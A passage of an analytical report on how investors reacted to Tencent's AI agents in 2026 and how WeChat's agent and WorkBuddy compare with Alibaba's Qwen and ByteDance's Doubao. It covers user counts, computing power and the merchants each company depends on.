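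On 19 November the shares fell to HK$348.60 during trading, their lowest since August 2024, according to the financial site 中金在线. The Thai news site RYT9 reported that they closed down 6.8%, which puts the closing price at about HK$347. The Hang Seng Tech Index fell 2.3%, so Tencent did about 4.5 percentage points worse.

In the same results announcement, Tencent reported more than 10 million daily users for WorkBuddy and said it had extended Xiaowei's test to more people and more uses. Investors may have been pleased with this and still sold because of the profits, and the share price shows only the combined effect.

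Between 10 March and 19 November, Tencent's shares fell about 37%. The Hang Seng Tech Index fell 28%, from 5,060.53 to the 3,649.14 close reported in 东方财富网's *11月19日港股收盘* (2026). So about three-quarters of Tencent's fall matched the general decline in Hong Kong technology shares. It would be wrong to attribute the whole 37% to investors' view of Tencent's AI plans, just as it was wrong to attribute the whole 7.27% to it in March.

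### Did investors value the WeChat agent more than the desktop agents?

These are the four days side by side:

| Day | Main news about Tencent | Change at the close | Compared with the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | WorkBuddy's launch the day before, QClaw's test | +7.3% | Ahead by less than 7.3 points, since technology shares rose |
| 19 March | More AI spending, fewer buy-backs | -6.8% | 4.8 points worse than the Hang Seng |
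| 2 June | Report of a WeChat agent prototype | +10.5% | About 6 points better than the Hang Seng Tech Index |
| 19 November | Operating profit below forecasts | -6.8% | 4.5 points worse than the Hang Seng Tech Index |

Tencent's shares rose more on the news about WeChat than on the news about the desktop agents, and this probably remains true after subtracting the market's movement. On 10 March, Tencent's excess return could have matched the 6 points of 2 June only if the Hang Seng Tech Index rose less than about 1.3%, which seems unlikely given the broad rebound. The June jump also had one obvious cause, while the March rise was due to the OpenClaw craze as well as WorkBuddy and QClaw.

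The difference is smaller in money than in percentages, because Tencent's share price started lower in June and each percentage point was worth less. The company's market value rose by about HK$416 billion in June and HK$340 billion in March.

The share price after The Information's report is harder to explain if investors cared most about the WeChat agent. The shares closed at about HK$553.50 on 10 March, hours before the report came out, and at about HK$550 on 18 March, a figure calculated from the next day's fall. They ended slightly lower after six trading days in which investors could respond to news of an agent for more than a billion users.

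One possible reason is that the report changed expectations very little. Tencent's managers had been talking about an agent in WeChat since November 2025, and the March timetable put it months away and came with a warning about delays. By June there was a prototype, and testing with outside users seemed close. If so, investors already valued the WeChat agent to some extent, and the June report made them more confident that it would arrive soon. This fits Bank of America's forecast in March that the agent would become a major focus for investors only in 9 to 18 months.

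Some investors who bought Tencent shares on 10 March, before The Information had published anything, may also have been betting on the WeChat agent and not only on desktop software. China Daily described QClaw as something Tencent would embed in WeChat's "ecosystem", and an investor could easily have taken it for an early version of that agent.

The numbers give some support to the idea that investors saw more value in the WeChat agent than in WorkBuddy and QClaw. That view also makes commercial sense, because WeChat already has the users, shops and payment system. But the comparison rests on two days with different market conditions and starting prices. It also reflects what investors thought in the spring, before WorkBuddy had millions of users and began to raise Tencent's cloud revenue.

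## Whether Tencent's platform challenges Alibaba

In March 2026 financial and technology sites began to argue that Tencent could challenge Alibaba in agents even with weaker models, because Tencent owns the app people already use to talk, pay and get services. By December Tencent had made more progress in office work than in errands. WorkBuddy had become one of China's most used office agents, but Xiaowei was still in a limited test while Alibaba's Qwen app was taking orders from the public.

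### Where the argument comes from

GuruFocus wrote in March that Alibaba still led in developing language models and in getting developers to adopt its open-source ones, but that Tencent could build on WeChat's 1.4 billion users. It thought the WeChat agent might launch as early as April if Tencent had enough computing power, but even the first outside test came about two months later than that. In *Tencent leverages WeChat ecosystem to lead AI agent race in China*, Chang wrote on 20 March that Tencent's quick release of agents across WeChat could change the competition in Chinese AI.

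Bloomberg made a similar case in June, but with two rivals instead of one. It reported, in a story carried by The Edge Singapore, that Tencent trailed both ByteDance and Alibaba in users and model quality. Three weeks later, Bloomberg's *Tencent testing new AI agent for WeChat workplace app* reported that Tencent had an advantage over both because its workplace app, WeCom, connects directly to WeChat.

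Korean coverage repeats the argument without adding much evidence. Three articles on the financial site Newspim are all based on Bloomberg stories, so they don't independently confirm Bloomberg's reporting. Newspim labels its 22 June article an AI translation. The article dates a WeChat statement to 23 June, the day after the article appeared, so at least one date is wrong. The 8 July article is also an AI translation, and the 29 October article is based on an AI translation that a reporter checked.

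In July, the Korean articles put Xiaowei at the centre of Tencent's counterattack, but by late October they described WorkBuddy as leading it. This change fits Tencent's decision over the summer to give WorkBuddy more resources.

### How much the models matter

Tencent's use of DeepSeek's models supports the claim that its own are behind. Xiaowei uses DeepSeek for some requests, and Dayuan, Tencent's first big agent for WeCom, runs on DeepSeek's V4 model, according to Bloomberg. Tencent began testing Dayuan in June. It can analyse a worker's group chats, emails and calendar, and write routine reports.

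However, a preview of Tencent's Hunyuan 3 ranked second in weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among many companies' models, according to Caixin's *Tencent Cloud Expands AI Agent Push as Yuanbao Races to Catch Rivals* (2026). Developers also choose by price, so the ranking doesn't prove that it was the second-best model, but few developers would use a bad model that much.

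程 (2026) reported in *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* that Alibaba has since released Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A more capable model matters much more for a long research task than for ordering coffee.

WorkBuddy's users can choose models from DeepSeek and other companies, so they don't have to wait for Tencent to catch up. This helps most in office work, where tasks are long and Tencent's weakness would otherwise be expected to hurt it most. It is probably the best point in favour of the platform argument, because a company can use another company's model fairly easily, especially an open-source one, but Tencent's rivals can't use its base of 1.4 billion users.

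### What Alibaba built for errands

Alibaba began with the services it owns, including the shopping site Taobao, its fast delivery service Flash Shopping, the travel agency Fliggy and the map app Amap. According to Wallstreetcn's *Qwen to Challenge WeChat in the Agent Arena* (2026), Alibaba spent about six months connecting dozens of its own agents for shopping, travel, government services and other tasks. It was also testing agents on Idle Fish, its second-hand marketplace.

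An Alibaba executive gave Wallstreetcn the example of hailing a taxi. The user tells Qwen the pickup point, the destination and a fare range of 10 to 15 yuan, and Qwen shows the available rides. The user doesn't have to open a taxi app or fill in a form.

Qwen relies on Alipay for payment, which belongs to Ant Group. Alibaba owns only about a third of Ant, so Alipay is a close affiliate rather than part of Alibaba. Alipay also has its own assistant. When Bloomberg described Xiaowei's test in June, it noted that Qwen and Alipay already offered similar help with daily tasks.

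On 3 June Alibaba announced that it would open Qwen to other companies' agents and skills. The coffee chain Luckin, KFC, the drinks chain Mixue and China Eastern Airlines were the first to test their services there. WeChat published its guidance for mini programs five days later. Alibaba was therefore months ahead with its own services but barely ahead with outside merchants, who were still testing at the time of the announcement.

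Alibaba also has ideas for agents that do more than save the user a few taps. A person close to the company described a shopper who wants a 10,000-yuan product but will only pay 7,000. The shopper could tell an agent to buy it if the price falls that far. If thousands of people did this, the seller would learn, before cutting the price, how many it could sell at 7,000 yuan.

This would be useful to sellers but might not always benefit shoppers. A seller who knows that many people will pay 7,000 yuan has less reason to offer the product for 6,500. The user would also have to trust an agent to make a large purchase days or weeks after the instruction, or be available to approve it when the price drops.

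### How many people order through Qwen

Wallstreetcn gives three figures for Qwen in early June:

- More than 100 million "service conversations" a day.
- 130 million people who had used its agents to get things done.
- 300 million transactions, of which 90% came from Qwen.

The last figure is ambiguous. It most likely means that people in China had made 300 million purchases through AI and that Qwen handled about 270 million of them. A person in the industry told Wallstreetcn that Qwen was the country's largest outlet for such purchases, which fits this reading. Wallstreetcn doesn't say who counted the transactions, but the numbers probably come from Alibaba, the only company that could easily count Qwen's orders.

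Even so, 270 million orders is a large number, and Tencent has not published a count of orders completed through Xiaowei. If the same 130 million people placed all 270 million orders, though, they averaged only about two each. Some of those orders presumably date from the giveaways around the Lunar New Year, when people could get something cheaply by ordering through an app.

The number of conversations is also a poor measure of shopping. If the 270 million orders built up over about six months, they averaged 1.5 million a day. There were 100 million conversations a day in June, so most must have ended without a purchase. Many people may have been checking a price, asking about the weather or planning a trip they would book elsewhere.

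This gives some support to *Alibaba vs. Tencent's battle*, aiproem's newsletter analysis, which is sceptical of both companies. It argues that Qwen hasn't really taken off or fundamentally changed how people shop, and that agents aren't yet mature enough for this. "Hasn't taken off" seems too harsh for an app that was China's second most used AI app in May, but two orders per person is far too few to count as a new habit.

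Alibaba has kept adding services. 程 reports that by November the Qwen app offered help in more than 20 areas, including shopping, travel, work and study.

### The contest in the office

CnTechPost reported that Alibaba fully opened QoderWork, an agent for office work that runs on the user's computer, on 3 March, six days before Tencent launched WorkBuddy. In mid-March, Alibaba added Wukong, a platform for companies that coordinates several agents.

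This head start didn't last. ETNews (2026), a Korean newspaper, reports that WorkBuddy had about 8 million monthly visits just after its launch, so its traffic more than doubled by June. ETNews argues that the companies now compete less over model quality than over which program people open first when they start work.

Alibaba also has a workplace platform, DingTalk. Like Tencent's WeCom and ByteDance's Feishu, it contains the messages and documents an agent needs for tasks such as writing a monthly report. WeCom's link to WeChat helps staff who deal with customers but does little for an engineer who only writes to colleagues.

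Alibaba reorganised its office agents into QwenWork over the summer. By November it had added a function that brings together a company's documents and meeting records, according to 饶 (2026) in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. WorkBuddy gained access to similar material in WeCom in October. The two products are now quite similar, so companies may choose the agent that works with the messaging app they already have.

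### Tencent and Alibaba side by side

| | Tencent | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Model | WeLM, a small model, with DeepSeek for some of Xiaowei's requests | Its own Qwen models, most recently Qwen4-Max |
| Users | 30 million a day in Xiaowei's test (Tencent, November) | 167 million a month in the Qwen app (QuestMobile, May) |
| Services | Mostly borrowed: Meituan, JD, Trip.com, Didi | Mostly owned: Taobao, Flash Shopping, Fliggy, Amap |
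| Payment | WeChat Pay | Alipay, owned by its affiliate Ant Group |
| Office product | WorkBuddy | QwenWork |
| Computing power | 79 billion yuan of capital spending in 2025 | 118 billion yuan of capital spending from April to September 2026, and its own AI chips |
| Stage of the errand agent | Limited test since June | Open to the public |

The user figures are not directly comparable. A daily count is always lower than a monthly one for the same app, and many people can't use Xiaowei yet.

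### What WeChat gives an agent

*AI生态之战打响* (熊, 2026) reports that analysts at the brokerage CLSA are optimistic about Tencent. They count more than 4 million mini programs and about a billion users, and estimate that a competitor would need at least ten years to match that.

This is probably true but may not matter much. Alibaba can sell someone dinner, a train ticket and a pair of shoes without 4 million mini programs, because it needs only the services that people use most often and already owns many of them. Alipay also has mini programs. A mini program helps Xiaowei only once its owner has connected it.

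WeChat's other advantage, its social network, is harder for Alibaba to match. A securities analyst told Wallstreetcn that investors were excited about an agent built on China's densest network of social connections. Many errands start in a conversation. If four friends agree on a restaurant in a group chat, Xiaowei could take the time and the number of people from their messages, whereas someone using Qwen would have to enter those details again.

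But Xiaowei has to read the chat to do this, and the complaints in September suggest that going much further would be risky for Tencent. Tencent can have either a fairly private assistant or one that picks up every useful detail in people's conversations, and the second would compete better with Alibaba.

Wallstreetcn is more doubtful that people will want an agent in WeChat. It argues that people open WeChat to talk to someone they know and open Qwen to get something done. Most visit a mini program only when they need it and then leave. A separate entrance for the agent would add one more button to a crowded app, while putting the agent among people's chats may disturb habits they have had for years.

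People already use WeChat for much more than talking, which weakens this argument. They order meals and taxis there through mini programs, and it is normal to leave once the task is done, as people do with a taxi app. Xiaowei's 30 million daily users also suggest that people will try an assistant in WeChat.

However, people who try an assistant may not order through it. Someone who has Xiaowei summarise articles every day may still order lunch through Alibaba.

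In early November, analysts at a large investment bank expected WorkBuddy and Xiaowei to help Tencent grow, according to IT-Times' *Tencent im Fokus* (2026). This forecast is about Tencent's business, which could grow considerably without taking any customers from Alibaba.

### Computing power

Tencent's shortage of AI chips is the clearest reason to doubt that it can soon offer an agent to all of WeChat's users, because serving a billion people takes far more computing power than running a limited test.

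Caixin reported in June, in an article reposted by Global Neighbours, that the shortage limited how much Tencent Cloud could sell to outside customers. Tencent was outside the top six in China's market for models as a service, in which companies pay to use a model on someone else's servers. Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, said in the article that Yuanbao was still the company's most heavily funded AI project. So the limited supply had to serve Yuanbao, WorkBuddy, Xiaowei and paying cloud customers.

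Tencent's TokenHub, which sells access to models, handled more than 5 trillion tokens a day at the time. WorkBuddy alone used about 20 times as many in November. The figures are five months apart and the token counts may not be comparable, but they suggest how quickly one popular agent can use up the chips that another needs.

Alibaba's capital expenditure was 67.8 billion yuan in the quarter to June and 50.5 billion in the quarter to September, according to 饶. Together, that is about one and a half times Tencent's capital expenditure for all of 2025. 饶's article appeared on Tencent's news site, but the figures come from Alibaba's accounts.

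Alibaba also designs AI chips. In August it introduced a system of linked chips that can run models with more than 2 trillion parameters, and it plans to release a new chip, the Zhenwu V900, in early 2027. Having its own chips should make Alibaba less dependent on American ones than Tencent is, though it needs manufacturers to produce its designs in large numbers.

The spending has strained Alibaba's finances. Bloomberg's *Alibaba, Tencent Investors Look Past Slow Growth to AI Potential* (2026) reported in May that Alibaba had made its first operating loss since 2021, partly because of AI. Alibaba was profitable again in the quarter to September, but 34.5 billion yuan more cash flowed out than came in. In August it raised HK$80 billion by selling new shares. Tencent could still afford to buy back shares, so its problem is more a shortage of chips than of money.

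Running agents is expensive for both companies. Alibaba's unit for AI models and apps, which includes Qwen and QwenWork, lost 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion in the quarter to September. Alibaba attributed the loss to investment in AI and the rising cost of running the Qwen app. Tencent's new AI products lost nearly 50% more in the same quarter. The two figures may not cover the same things, but there is no sign that Tencent's slower release of Xiaowei has made its AI cheaper overall.

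Alibaba may also have to slow its investment. In May its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said it was likely to spend "far, far" more than its earlier target. In November, after changes to export rules on computing power, he said it might scale back its long-term data-centre plans. A cutback could narrow the gap with Tencent, but the new rules affect Tencent too, and Alibaba still expects its largest investments to come in 2027 and the first half of 2028.

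### Owning the services or borrowing them

Tencent owns the app where users make requests, but usually doesn't own the company that fulfills them. 熊 lists Meituan, JD, Trip.com and Didi among the companies that had announced cooperation with Tencent on agents by mid-June.

The difference matters in a task that involves several companies. 熊 describes a user who tells WeChat's agent that they are going to Shanghai tomorrow. The agent could request flights from Trip.com, hotels from another travel company and a ride from Didi, then let the user pay for everything with WeChat Pay. If the flight is delayed by three hours, the agent has to move the ride and perhaps the hotel booking, while dealing with three companies that have different rules.

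Alibaba could offer most of this trip through Fliggy and Amap. It can decide how its own services share information and which one is responsible for a mistake, without negotiating with other companies. It also earns money from the bookings. But Fliggy still needs airlines and hotels to cooperate, so Alibaba avoids only some of the coordination.

Users are also at a disadvantage, because a company that sells a service has a reason to make its agent recommend that service, even if a competitor is cheaper. Xiaowei could in principle choose more freely among companies, though Tencent's interests in advertising and shops could affect its choices.

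The biggest risk in Tencent's dependence on merchants is that one of them could leave. If Meituan decided to keep customers on its own app, Xiaowei would lose an important source of takeaway meals. This doesn't seem very likely at the moment. Meituan competes with Alibaba's Flash Shopping, JD with Taobao, Trip.com with Fliggy and Didi with Amap's taxi service. If orders move to agents, these companies would surely prefer an agent run by Tencent to one run by Alibaba.

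Smaller differences may disappear as merchants join both platforms. KFC is a WeChat partner and was among the first companies to test an agent on Qwen. Unless Tencent or Alibaba makes merchants choose, people will be able to order from KFC through either.

Time is a bigger problem for Tencent. Wallstreetcn points out that Tencent has added major businesses to WeChat, including WeChat Pay and the short-video service Channels, but each took three to five years. By that standard, a delay of a few months for Xiaowei is not unusual. But Alibaba can use those months to learn from real orders which errands people will trust to an agent, while Tencent is still learning from a selected group.

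### Where ByteDance fits in

A comparison of Tencent and Alibaba leaves out ByteDance, whose Doubao is the most popular AI app in China. Doubao had more than twice as many monthly users as Alibaba's Qwen in May. If an agent's success depends on how many people already talk to it, ByteDance is the strongest competitor.

Some articles for investors leave out ByteDance because it isn't listed on a stock exchange. GuruFocus wrote its comparison for readers choosing between Chinese technology shares, so it compared Tencent's shares with Alibaba's.

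ByteDance also competes for office users. It launched ArkClaw, a cloud-based agent, on the same day in March that Tencent launched WorkBuddy, and followed it with Doubao Work in August. ByteDance can connect both to Feishu, as Tencent connects WorkBuddy to WeCom.

Tencent's position in errands is less certain. ciw.news argues that ByteDance and Alibaba already lead in standalone AI apps and that Tencent has therefore chosen to connect other companies' services. Wallstreetcn argues that Doubao is best at companionship and content, while Qwen is built for getting things done. It concludes that several agents will succeed in different ways, and lists Doubao, Qwen and ChatGPT. The list omits WeChat's agent, though much of the article is about it, and includes ChatGPT, which isn't officially available in mainland China.

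The division between content and errands may not last. ByteDance's video app Douyin already sells goods and restaurant vouchers, so ByteDance could connect Doubao to those services if it wants Doubao to take more orders. ByteDance has no messaging app on the scale of WeChat, and when it tried to reach other companies' apps through a phone assistant, Tencent and banks resisted. But it doesn't need access to WeChat chats to sell a restaurant voucher to someone who is asking Doubao where to eat.
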